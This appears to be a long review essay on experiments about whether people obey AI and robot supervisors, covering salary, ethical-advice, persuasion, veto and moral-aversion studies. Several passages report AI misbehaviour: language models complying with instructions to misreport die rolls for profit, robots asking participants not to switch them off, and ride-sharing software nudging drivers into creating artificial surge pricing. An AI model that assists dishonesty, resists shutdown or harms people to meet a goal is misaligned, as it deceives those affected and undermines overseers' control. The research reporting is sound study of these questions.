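To explain the gap, the researchers proposed that an AI supervisor has less influence because people perceive less of a mind in it, and they tested this by changing the supervisors' descriptions. In the second experiment, one AI had little computing power and no emotions, while another had a human name, a human-like voice, high computing power and supposedly the ability to feel. In the third, Alex Davie was described as either empathetic and good at planning ahead or poor at both. The table compares the two experiments, ordering the supervisors by how much mind participants saw in them.

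| Supervisor | Perceived mind | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| AI without emotions, little computing power | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| AI without further description | 2.66 | 0.27 |
| AI with emotions, high computing power | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| Human poor at empathy and planning | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| Human without further description | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| Human good at empathy and planning | 5.06 | 0.42 |

The descriptions of the AI changed what people believed about it but not what they did, while the descriptions of the human changed both. This fits the theory only if perceived mind starts to matter somewhere above 3.6, a level that no AI in the experiments reached. Competence is a simpler explanation for the lower half of the table, since people may discount instructions from a manager who has trouble thinking things through because they consider him a bad manager. Perceived mind may therefore explain part of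 the gap between humans and machines, but the experiments don't establish that it does.

An AI may still be useful to an unfair employer. In the first experiment it had about three-quarters as much influence as the human, and one program can send the same instruction to every human resources officer in a company at once.

### Advice to do good

If people resisted CompNet because its order was wrong, they should be more willing to follow an AI that recommends something ethical. In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) tested this in six scenario experiments on a Chinese online platform. Participants imagined being employees and decided, for example, how many weekend hours they would volunteer for environmental work or how much of a 10,000-yuan bonus they would give to a colleague in trouble. A human manager or an algorithm then recommended a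 figure, usually a generous one (416 hours a year, or 5,600 yuan), and participants decided again. The researchers measured adherence with the same formula.

The algorithm had less influence here as well. In an appeal for a team member whose family had fallen on hard times, participants moved on average the whole way to the human's figure (1.02) and two-thirds of the way to the algorithm's (0.67). In a charity walk, for which the supervisor suggested 14,000 steps a day, the scores were 0.64 for the human and 0.45 for the algorithm. Across the four experiments that simply compared the two supervisors, the effect size (d) ranged from 0.30 to 0.37. The volunteering result was weak on its own, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, gender and knowledge of AI. But the algorithm had less influence across different good causes, so chance is an unlikely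 explanation.

People therefore seem to give less weight to instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, whether the instructions are mean or generous. This counts against the hopeful reading of the salary experiments, that employees resist a machine for moral reasons, and suggests they may just find it easier to ignore. People also obeyed the human more in the Manitoba and Poland experiments, where the tasks were dull and had no moral content, so moral concerns are probably not needed to produce the gap, although they could widen it.

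Xu and colleagues proposed another explanation, evaluation apprehension, the worry that somebody will think badly of you. They asked participants whether they agreed, for example, that the manager or the algorithm would look down on them if they performed poorly. Participants worried somewhat less about being judged by the algorithm, but in the experiment on the hard-pressed team member, this difference accounted for only about a ninth of the gap in adherence (0.04 out of 0.35). Participants' overall ratings of the supervisor's mind did not explain the gap, though its perceived ability to act, and particularly to communicate, explained a little of it.

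Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied what the supervisor would evaluate. Some of the 272 participants read that the supervisor would evaluate and report on everything they said and did, including their donation to earthquake victims. The rest read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work. When the donation was evaluated, participants moved 0.72 of the way for a human and 0.50 for an algorithm. When it wasn't, there was no significant difference. So a human supervisor's advantage seems to depend on being able to judge the person, and it persists even if the machine keeps an equally thorough record. An employee may fear for her bonus under either supervisor, but she is less likely to feel ashamed in front of an algorithm.

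The two explanations are compatible, because people have little reason to worry about the contempt of something that has no opinions. Xu and colleagues found that an algorithm named "Archie" that introduced itself in the first person had more influence than an impersonal one. They also reported that this gap disappeared among people who tend to see human qualities in objects, but the evidence for that is weaker. The estimated gap was 0.30 for people low in that tendency and 0.19 for people high in it, and given the margins of error, these estimates are too close to show a real difference between the two groups.

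All of these participants were free to refuse, and those in the charity-walk experiment read a reminder that they could. None risked a real salary or gave away a real bonus. The supervisors in the scenarios formally held power over them, but their instructions were closer to strong advice than to commands, so the results are a better guide to influence at work than to obedience under threat.

### The people behind the machine

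A serious objection to all the laboratory results is that participants may be obeying the human researcher, with the robot only passing on the orders. A participant who renames files for a robot has agreed to take part in university research, and a human researcher has introduced the robot and asked her to work with it. The Manitoba team saw signs of this problem, and had strengthened the impression that people were in charge by telling participants they were helping the engineering department test the robot.

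The objection applies to human authority as well. Milgram's experimenter was a stranger in a lab coat whose authority came from Yale and from science, and few people would have obeyed him if he had asked them on the street to electrocute somebody. In the Manitoba experiment, the same university ran the sessions with both versions of Jim, so the institution alone cannot explain the 40-point gap in obedience between them. It could, in principle, explain all of the 46 percent who obeyed the robot. To find out, researchers would need another group that received the same four prods from a source with no apparent authority, such as a card on the desk.

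In a follow-up study at Manitoba, *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young compared a robot that seemed to act by itself with one under remote control. If people obey the human behind the robot, they might obey more when that human is visibly controlling it. The researchers found no effect of perceived autonomy on obedience. But the study had only 32 participants, and people in both groups knew that scientists had put the robot there. At most, the result suggests that it does not much matter whether a person is controlling the robot at that moment.

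Another team tried to remove the experimenter by recruiting nobody beforehand, so that no researcher would stand out as the real authority. On two Sunday afternoons they placed a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in front of a main exit of a public building. The robot detected people who approached and told them in a low voice that the exit was closed and they should use another, which was 30 metres away. People had room to walk around the robot and open the door. In a preliminary version it held a sign with the same message, and 29 of 37 people (78 percent) went to the other exit. In the main version it had no sign, but if someone kept coming it raised its body and spread its arms, moving faster if the person approached faster. Of 48 people, 29 (60 percent) obeyed.

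People rated the second version more aggressive than the first, at 2.35 against 1.73 on a scale of 1 to 5. But the sign had also disappeared in the second version, and a gap of this size could be chance, so the result doesn't show that threats backfire. The team thought that people had obeyed out of trust more than fear, partly because those who obeyed had scored higher when asked how safe they felt. However, the questionnaire defined the top of that scale as "extremely unsafe", so a high score could mean that they felt safe or unsafe.

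The experiment shows that people will change their route for a robot that they have never met and that no scientist has introduced, but it is less clear that they were obeying it. Those who took the other exit may have believed that this one was closed and used the robot as a source of information, like a road sign. They may also have assumed that the building's management had put it there. A robot guard without an owner would seem much stranger. The experiment also had no human guard for comparison.

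The best reply to the objection is that machines outside the laboratory have owners too. A driver who follows dispatching software because her employer would otherwise dismiss her is still following the software. A study of whether workers or soldiers would carry out a machine's orders should measure the combined influence of the machine and the institution. Participants in Manitoba could leave without losing anything, whereas an employer can withhold wages and an army can imprison people. The experiments could therefore understate how many people would comply with a machine leader, while also exaggerating the machine's own part in that compliance.

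Most of the machines in these experiments were also poor stand-ins for a modern AI supervisor. An operator spoke for Manitoba's Nao, the robot in the shock experiment followed a script, and CompNet was a written message or a synthetic voice. The robot at the exit acted on its own but gave only one message. A supervisor built on a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can answer a worker's objection with reasons, which might make it harder to dismiss as broken or mindless. The worker might equally dispute those reasons, and poor ones could damage the supervisor's authority more than a robot's unexplained insistence that the experiment must continue.

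The reply about owners holds only while the machine's instructions match its owners' wishes. In another experiment, the experimenter told 106 people to switch off a social robot when they finished working with it. At the end, the robot asked them not to. A third left it on, and people with favourable attitudes to robots were more likely to do so. Leaving a robot switched on has almost no consequences, so even a third may be a high estimate of how many people would side with a machine against those in charge of it when the stakes were high.

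## How trust in command differs from trust in cooperation

A person under command has to trust the machine's aims and fairness as well as its competence, and has to expect some remedy when it errs. A truck driver who follows a navigation app needs little more than accurate maps, because she can choose the destination and ignore the route. Under an AI supervisor she can do neither. The supervisor could have accurate data on every road in the district and still cancel her rest break to save ten minutes, or send her over the icy pass every night while a colleague gets the valley. If it wrongly records her as late and she loses a bonus, she needs somebody who can correct the record.

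A person who cooperates with a machine keeps the right to decide, so she has much less need to trust its aims. Even an adviser with bad aims can be useful to someone who knows about them. A car buyer can use a salesman's facts and ignore his recommendation, but she could not do that if he had the power to sign for her.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that people judge a partner's conduct by the type of relationship they are in. A boss may give an employee orders, but even a highly skilled employee may not give the boss orders. In one of their examples, a chatbot declines to talk to a user about loneliness. This seems reasonable if the chatbot is a maths tutor, but looks like a fault if it is an app that screens people for mental health problems. They sort the functions of relationships into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating,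 and a job combines hierarchy with transaction. They use "cooperation" broadly, to include obeying a boss.

On this account, promoting a machine from adviser to boss changes what people may expect of it, even if the software stays the same. Earp and colleagues also describe relationships with AI as layered, because the company that provides the system shapes them too. A worker's trust in an AI boss is then partly trust in a software company she has no contract with. The model is a theory about how norms might carry over from people to machines, and experiments need to test whether they do.

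Yasseri and colleagues note that people may expect a machine partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied to them about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing against bots. A machine teammate depends on people's willingness to cooperate, but a machine commander could do without much of it as long as somebody enforced its orders.

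### Machines as equals

A machine with no authority over people can still influence them more than another person does. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), participants made estimates over 66 rounds with a human, robot or computer partner. The researchers measured how much the partner's estimate affected the participant's final decision, with 0.5 meaning that both estimates counted equally. The average was 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the human, so on average participants gave more weight to their own estimates with all three partners. At these averages, a person who first estimated 100 and whose partner estimated 120 would finish at about 107 with the robot and 105 with the human.

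The salary and donation experiments found the opposite, with participants shifting their decisions more for a human supervisor than for an AI. Rank could explain the difference, but so could the task, since a salary cut, unlike an estimate, has no right answer.

Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini tested the effect of the task directly in *Social influences in the digital era* (2022). In their first study, 156 people looked at pictures of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them. They then saw two estimates, one labelled as an AI's and the other as a human's, and gave their own. One estimate was always 15 percent too high and the other 15 percent too low. For a picture of 200 dots, some participants read that the AI's estimate was 230 and the human's was 170, and others read the reverse. Without this swap, people who habitually guess high would seem to be following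 whichever source had given the high estimate.

The researchers measured the distance between the participant's answer and each source:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|\text{participant's estimate} - \text{source's estimate}|}{\text{participant's estimate}}$$

If a participant answered 215, the distance would be 0.07 from an AI's answer of 230 and 0.21 from a human's answer of 170. On average, participants' answers were closer to the AI's. A second study, with 102 people, used evocative images instead of dots. Participants rated how well two concepts fitted each image, one supposedly proposed by an AI and the other by a human. This time they conformed more to the human.

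Riva and colleagues had predicted both results, on the theory that people follow whichever source they think is better at the job. The AI in these studies had no authority, and participants saw both sources side by side, which rarely happens to someone receiving an order. But leaders have to answer both kinds of question. Finding out which road is open is a factual task, like counting dots, while deciding which driver should take the dangerous road is a matter of judgment. If the pattern holds, people will be slower to accept a machine's answer to the second question.

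### Promoting the robot

Experiments that give a robot higher rank have produced results that seem to conflict. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) reported in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* that robots in power can have more influence than humans on people's decisions. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* that a robot persuaded people more as a peer than as an authority.

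Saunderson and Nejat had Pepper, the humanoid robot that later supervised file-renaming in Poland, make suggestions to people taking difficult tests of attention and memory. Participants gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. In one test, they listened to a series of directions (up, down, left, right) and had to say where on a grid the directions led. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* includes a recording in which someone guesses row 6, column 1, and Pepper suggests row 7.

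Half of the 32 participants met Saunderson, who acted as the experimenter and presented the robot Pepper as a helper. The other half met only Pepper, which invited them in and ran the whole study while Saunderson watched through a camera. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was around 60 percent persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge was about 45 percent persuasive with women and 25 percent with men. Saunderson suggested that the men may have felt their status threatened, though he called this speculative. Only 16 people had the robot in charge, so the difference between men and women is based on only a few people of each sex.

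The two conditions differed in more than rank, because the helper robot came with a human who vouched for it and stayed to hear the answers, while the robot in charge had no human beside it. Xu and colleagues found that a human supervisor's advantage depended on being able to judge the participant. Similarly, some participants may have listened more carefully to the helper because a scientist would see if they ignored it. A better comparison would keep the human in the room in both conditions and change only who was in charge.

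Pepper also controlled money. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* explains that each person did three tasks twice, first with rewards for correct answers and then with penalties for wrong ones. Pepper persuaded people more with rewards. Saunderson and Nejat explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. If participants saw Pepper's answer as the safer choice, they would take it to secure a reward but gamble on their own guess to escape a penalty. But the penalties always came second, so participants could also have relied on Pepper less because they had already practised the tasks and formed an opinion of its advice.

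The two findings on rank are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in charge with the same robot as a helper, while Hou and colleagues compared robots in power with humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot changes 60 percent of people's answers as a colleague and 40 percent as a boss, while a human colleague changes 30 percent. The robot would then have a third less influence as a boss than as a colleague, but still more than the human.

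The experiments may also differ in the kind of power they gave the robot. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024), a review of the field, notes that many psychologists now define power as control over things that another person values. The review uses an older scheme with five sources of power: rewards, punishments, expertise, a position that others accept as legitimate, and others' wish to identify with the holder. A robot can have some of these without the rest. Pepper had a title and money to hand out, but Saunderson doubted that people saw it as a legitimate authority, because they shared no identity with it and had not worked with it before.

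*Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on legitimacy, with 431 participants in total. In two of them, either a robot or a human held power, and the researchers used competence and fair procedure to make that power seem legitimate or illegitimate, or gave no explanation for it. People complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power did not. According to a review of the paper, the third experiment gave no such cues, and people saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, which accounted for their lower compliance with the robot. The robot was mostly virtual and the decisions were about allocating resources, so the finding is limited evidence about warehouses and much weaker evidence about battlefields. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) also proposes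 legitimacy as a reason why employees comply, together with social presence, the sense that somebody is there.

Legitimacy would explain why acting dominant doesn't help a robot gain trust. In one experiment described in Hou and colleagues' review, people watched videos of a dominant or a submissive robot and found the dominant one less trustworthy. In another study from the review, people usually followed a human's instruction over a robot's, but followed the robot when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority. A machine leader may therefore gain more from a good explanation of why it is in charge than from a commanding voice.

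Being persuaded is also different from obeying. Everyone who worked under Pepper sat down when it asked, did the tests it set and finished the study. They doubted its answers about the grid but accepted its right to run the session, so Saunderson and Nejat's result is mainly about persuasion. A commander rarely needs soldiers to change their minds about a fact, as long as they carry out the order.

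### Cooking with the wrong ingredient

*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) shows more clearly what people do when they can see that the machine is wrong. In the study, 39 people each cooked two recipes with a robot arm in a pretend kitchen, and the analysis covered 38 of them. When the robot was the supervisor, it announced each step and handed over the ingredients unasked. When it was the subordinate, it waited for the participant to say "Please give me" and name an ingredient. Once in each recipe, it delivered the wrong ingredient, a mushroom instead of sausage or a zucchini instead of spinach, and then passed the right one.

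People tended to comply with the robot supervisor even when it was wrong. One participant heard the instruction to chop the sausage, picked up the mushroom, checked the recipe, asked "What if it is wrong?" and put the mushroom in the pot. The participant had noticed the error but still used the ingredient the robot delivered rather than the one it named, so low trust in that instruction was not enough to stop the action.

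The supervisor robot also received higher trust scores than the subordinate, but only in the second recipe. In the first, the robot corrected its mistake in silence, and its rank made no detectable difference to trust. In the second, it admitted the mistake and either promised to do better or explained that its vision system confused food of the same colour. Promises worked better than explanations for both ranks. This is understandable, because a promise expresses good intentions, while this explanation implied that the fault was likely to recur. But a worker under an unreliable supervisor would be safer with the explanation, because she would know when to check.

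The experiment doesn't show that rank alone makes people trust a robot. The subordinate robot introduced itself as still learning and in need of supervision, so it sounded less competent as well as lower in rank. Also, nobody was going to eat the food, so a participant who suspected a mistake had little reason to disrupt the session by objecting.

Rank may also affect how easily people refuse. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) reports an experiment in which a robot asked people not to switch it off. In the preceding task, some participants had ranked above the robot and others had been its equals. Those who had ranked above it refused more quickly and took longer if they agreed. Discomfort and tension made people more likely to grant the request, so uneasy subordinates may not be more cautious about obeying a machine.

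The Hungarian team did not include a robot that ranked above the participant. They argued that robots cannot yet have power over people when several choices are feasible, though they accepted that some machines, such as security robots, already have authority over people because of their programmed tasks. Software that assigns drivers to routes seems to do what they said robots could not yet do.

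### When people command machines

Machine leaders will usually have human superiors who set their goals. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this relationship by letting people instruct machines to report the results of ten die rolls. Each roll paid as many cents as the number reported, so honest reporting would earn about 35 cents in total on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60.

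In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated instructed the machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report 2". Others chose a set of example reports to train the machine on, either an honest set, one with some cheating or one with only sixes. The rest turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

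| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, with a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By a machine, trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine, with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

The less exactly people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. In a second study, people who chose to delegate cheated at nearly the same rates. The drop in honesty from 95 to 75 percent surprised the researchers, since writing "if it is a 2, report 6" makes the intent to cheat hard to deny.

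In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for machine and human subordinates. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for detectably more of it from machines than from humans. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. The human subordinates were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

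Warnings made the models comply less but usually did not stop them. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Writing such a ban requires someone to foresee the particular form of cheating. All four models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

For a worker under a machine leader, these results concern the aims behind her orders. An executive who would hesitate to tell a human manager to cheat the staff can give a program the goal of lowering costs and not ask how it does so. A human manager might have objected, but a program may pass the harm along as a schedule or a pay rule. The workers could then be the first people below the executive able to object on moral grounds, and they would see only their own small part of the plan.

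### From timetable to dismissal

Something similar has happened in algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or rating performance. Köbis and colleagues cite ride-sharing algorithms, tasked with maximising profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. The drivers had no obvious reason to doubt the software's competence, because it was achieving its goal effectively. But a driver who got such a message could not easily tell why the software was directing her elsewhere, and by following it she helped to raise fares artificially for her own passengers.

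Workers can protect themselves from some management mistakes more easily than others. A worker will notice a bad timetable within days, and can often swap shifts with colleagues. If software assigns her more deliveries than anyone could make, she can show that there isn't enough time. An appraisal is harder to contest because she would need to know the standard and probably her colleagues' scores too. A wrongful dismissal does the most damage, and it also removes her from the workplace, where she could most easily have found evidence and allies.

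If people reasoned only in this way, they should accept scheduling by software fairly readily but be very reluctant to let it dismiss anyone. In Quinnipiac's poll on AI supervisors, however, 80 percent refused one that assigned tasks and set schedules. That result fits poorly unless many of them imagined that it could dismiss people too. If they did, an employer who wants software to plan shifts would do better to state what it can't do than to advertise how well it plans.

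Xu and colleagues' results suggest that workers feel less ashamed in front of an algorithm. If so, appraisal by a machine might be less unpopular than its risks imply. Workers could still consider a low score unfair, and they might be more inclined to contest it because they wouldn't have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings.

The layers that Earp and colleagues describe cause practical trouble when a worker tries to get a mistake corrected. A human manager who has made a mistake can reopen the case that afternoon. When software gives a driver a low rating, the supervisor's office may not know why, and the provider may know how the program works but nothing about the driver. An appeal is useful only if it reaches someone with both the facts and the power to change the result. Without such a person, a worker has reason to distrust even a very accurate machine, because its rare mistakes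 would be permanent.

### What a veto is worth

Letting people overrule the machine is the most direct protection, but it can make decisions worse. In a hypothetical case, a machine gives 1,000 orders, each a choice between two options, and gets 900 right. Its human partner overturns 60 percent of the wrong orders and 10 percent of the correct ones. This fixes 60 decisions but spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90 to 87 percent. If the partner overturned only 5 percent of the correct orders, 45 would be spoiled and accuracy would rise to 91.5 percent.

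In general, let $p$ be the machine's accuracy, $e$ the share of its errors that the person overturns and $c$ the share of its correct orders that the person overturns. Then

$$\text{accuracy with veto} = p(1-c) + (1-p)e$$

The veto raises accuracy only if it rescues more decisions than it spoils, which means $(1-p)e > pc$, or

$$\frac{e}{c} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong order as a correct one. That means more than half of the vetoes must be right. The ratio is 6 in the first case above and 12 in the second. Throughout the table, the person overturns 60 percent of the machine's errors.

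| Machine's accuracy | Correct orders overturned | Accuracy with veto |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 87% |
| 90% | 5% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 5% | 94.65% |

As the machine improves, the person has to become much more selective about which orders to overturn. If the machine is 99 percent accurate, a person who overturns 60 percent of its errors must overturn no more than about six correct orders in a thousand to avoid lowering overall accuracy. Because $e$ counts only the errors that the person overturns, the cook who checked the recipe but still put the mushroom in the pot did not increase it.

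Under command, a veto is usually disobedience, and the threat of punishment discourages it. If the threat made people overturn half as many correct orders and half as many mistaken ones, the first partner's accuracy would rise from 87 to 88.5 percent and the second partner's would fall from 91.5 to 90.75 percent. A penalty on all refusals therefore reduces both the harm from poor judges and the benefit from good ones. A rule that allowed refusal for a stated reason might work better, if people found it harder to give a reason for their mistaken refusals than for their correct ones.

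The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the first case, the partner overturns 90 good decisions to prevent 60 bad ones, so the veto is still worth having if carrying out a bad order does more than one and a half times as much harm as blocking a good one. Carrying out a wrong order to fire may kill a family, while overturning a correct one may only make the unit wait and look again. But delay can also kill, for instance when a missile is on its way, and then the same partner would do better not to intervene.

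Accuracy also measures only how well a machine meets its goal, even if the goal is wrong. Suppose a dispatching program picks the fastest road for its cargo 99 percent of the time, but that road is often under fire. A driver who refuses to take it will lower the program's score, but she may be right to refuse.

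## Objections to machines deciding who lives and dies

People may object to a machine making life-and-death decisions at all, even if it decides well. The psychologists Bigman and Gray tested this objection in nine studies, published in 2018 as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They recruited adults in the United States and Canada through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most participants judged a short story about a decision by a human or a machine.

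### Driving, parole, surgery and missiles

In the first study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the driver or program to make the decisions, that the driver or program should be the one to make them, and that the law or another authority should forbid this. The average of the three ratings, with the last reversed, measured how permissible participants found it for the driver or program to decide. The human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

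This difference is very large (d = 1.60). If scores followed a bell curve, then about 87 percent of the time a random participant who rated the human would give a higher score than one who rated the program. In the salary experiments, where people followed an AI supervisor less than a human one, d was at most 0.44. People may therefore object strongly to a machine's authority but follow its instructions only a little less than a human's, though the two sets of studies involved different decisions.

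In the second study, either a government supercomputer called CompNet or a committee of experts and community representatives made parole decisions. Participants also read that a convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony were important, which may have made a computer seem especially unsuitable.

People might have objected only because they expected machines to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray told later participants how the decision turned out. In the medical story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. In the military story, a drone spots a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad, and either a colonel or a computer decides to fire a missile.

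| Decision and outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, outcome unknown | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole, outcome unknown | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Missile misses the terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Missile, average of a good and a bad ending | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

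A good outcome raised the ratings but did not close the gap between the computer and the colonel. In the study behind the last row, some participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few civilians, while others read that it killed four children. The good outcome added 0.71 to the average rating, and having the colonel decide instead of the computer added 1.63, so who decided mattered more than twice as much as the outcome. Participants need not have been indifferent to the deaths, because they were judging who should make such decisions, and the result of one strike is weak evidence about that.

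The human deciders, Dr. Jones and the colonel, also scored below the midpoint of 3 when children died, so some of the opposition was to the operation or the strike itself. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test decisions without a moral side, and people might object to machines making those too.

All the participants were bystanders to an imaginary event, and nobody asked them to carry out the machine's decision, so their ratings don't show how they would behave in a simulated attack. The ratings also don't settle the philosophical question of whether killing by a machine offends human dignity.

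### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray proposed that people object because they see machines as lacking a full mind. They divided perceived mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel pain, fear, compassion and the like. Participants in the parole study thought the computer, CompNet, could think to some extent but feel almost nothing. They rated it 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

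To test whether these beliefs explained the objection, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap is associated with an intermediate factor. First, they measured how much lower participants rated the computer's agency, which was 1.15 points. Then they estimated how permissibility varied with agency among people who had read about the same decider and rated its experience equally. Each extra point of agency went with about 0.68 more permissibility. Multiplying the two gives 0.78, the part of the gap linked to thinking. The same calculation for experience gives 0.18, which leaves 0.64 unexplained:

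$$1.60 = 0.78 + 0.18 + 0.64$$

The table gives results for all the studies that used this method. Its figures are twice the published coefficients, which measure half the distance between human and machine. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Decision | Story mentioned compassion | Gap | Linked to thinking | Linked to feeling | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | No | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
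| Surgery, Jason recovers | No | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |
| Missile, bad ending, reworded | No | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Missile, bad ending | Yes | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Missile, good and bad endings | Yes | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, Jason dies | Yes | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |

Perceived mind accounts for most of the gap in every row. The negative figures, and the 0.36 for feeling in the successful surgery, could be due to chance. How much of the gap was linked to thinking and how much to feeling depended partly on the wording of the stories. In three studies, the story described the human as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When the researchers removed this contrast from the missile story, the part linked to feeling fell from 0.86 to 0.54 and the part linked to thinking doubled. The gap shrank only a little,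 so the wording did not create the aversion.

Mediation analysis fits the theory without proving it, because the researchers assigned people a decider but not a belief about its mind. In the surgery and missile studies, participants rated permissibility before mind, so someone who had just objected to HealthComp might have rated its mind lower to be consistent. Doubts about competence could also have lowered both ratings, since a computer that seems unable to think or plan will also seem likely to choose badly. A better test is to increase how much mind people see in a machine and check whether they object less.

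### Emotion, advice and expertise

Bigman and Gray tried this by giving HealthComp a voice. Some participants heard an expressive voice that claimed to feel emotions, while others heard a flat voice that said it had none. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a machine that seems to feel may unsettle people, which would cancel any benefit. Perceived experience may also have remained too low to matter, since human doctors scored about 4. Describing the AI as emotional had not helped in the salary experiments either. Neither result refutes the theory, but both count against the idea that a warmer voice will make people accept a machine leader.

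Limiting the machine to advice worked better. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason's surgery, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone and 64 chose Dr. Jones with advice from HealthComp. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about medical scans followed a similar pattern. However, this remedy makes machines more acceptable by having them cooperate with people instead of commanding them, so it does not make a machine leader more acceptable.

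The researchers also raised the machine's expertise and asked 201 people to choose between HealthComp and the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, only 7 percent of participants chose HealthComp. That share was 72 percent when HealthComp's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75. The other 28 percent preferred the doctor, although at those rates his decisions would turn out badly five times as often.

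The advantage disappeared when people judged only one decider. In another experiment, each participant read about either HealthComp or Dr. Jones, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent, and learned that doctors averaged 75 percent. The higher success rate had no detectable effect on permissibility. Even with a 95 percent success rate, HealthComp scored 2.63, compared with 2.94 for an average Dr. Jones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

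A better record did not detectably help either the machine or Dr. Jones. Participants apparently paid little attention to success rates, whether the doctor's or the machine's, unless they had to choose between two of them. An army that wanted soldiers to accept a machine commander would therefore do better to show them the machine's record beside a human commander's than to quote it alone. Even then, the 72 percent may be too optimistic, because those participants could not choose to combine the doctor with the machine.

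### Blame for a sacrifice

After a machine makes a decision, people also judge whether it chose rightly and how much blame it deserves. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) describes a coal mine where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman, a robot or an AI can switch it to a side track, where it would kill one miner who can't hear it coming. Participants read what one of them did, then rated on a slider how much blame that agent deserved.

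In the first experiment, with 633 people, the repairman's average blame rating was 47.9 for switching the train, which killed one person, and 27.8 for leaving it alone, which let four die. A mechanical-looking robot's average was 24.0 for switching the train and 31.4 for leaving it alone. People therefore blamed the man more for switching the train and the robot slightly more for leaving it alone.

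The robot's appearance may have made a difference. Some participants saw a drawing of a humanoid robot with the same written description, and they blamed it in the same pattern as the man. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical body makes people think of a robot as rational and unaffected by guilt, so that sacrificing one person to save four seems more acceptable. The evidence for this is weak. When the two robots were compared directly, the difference could have been due to chance, and a second experiment with 941 people failed to reproduce the pattern. A third found it again, but just short of the usual level of statistical significance. In the first experiment, the difference between the man and the mechanical robot also disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner".

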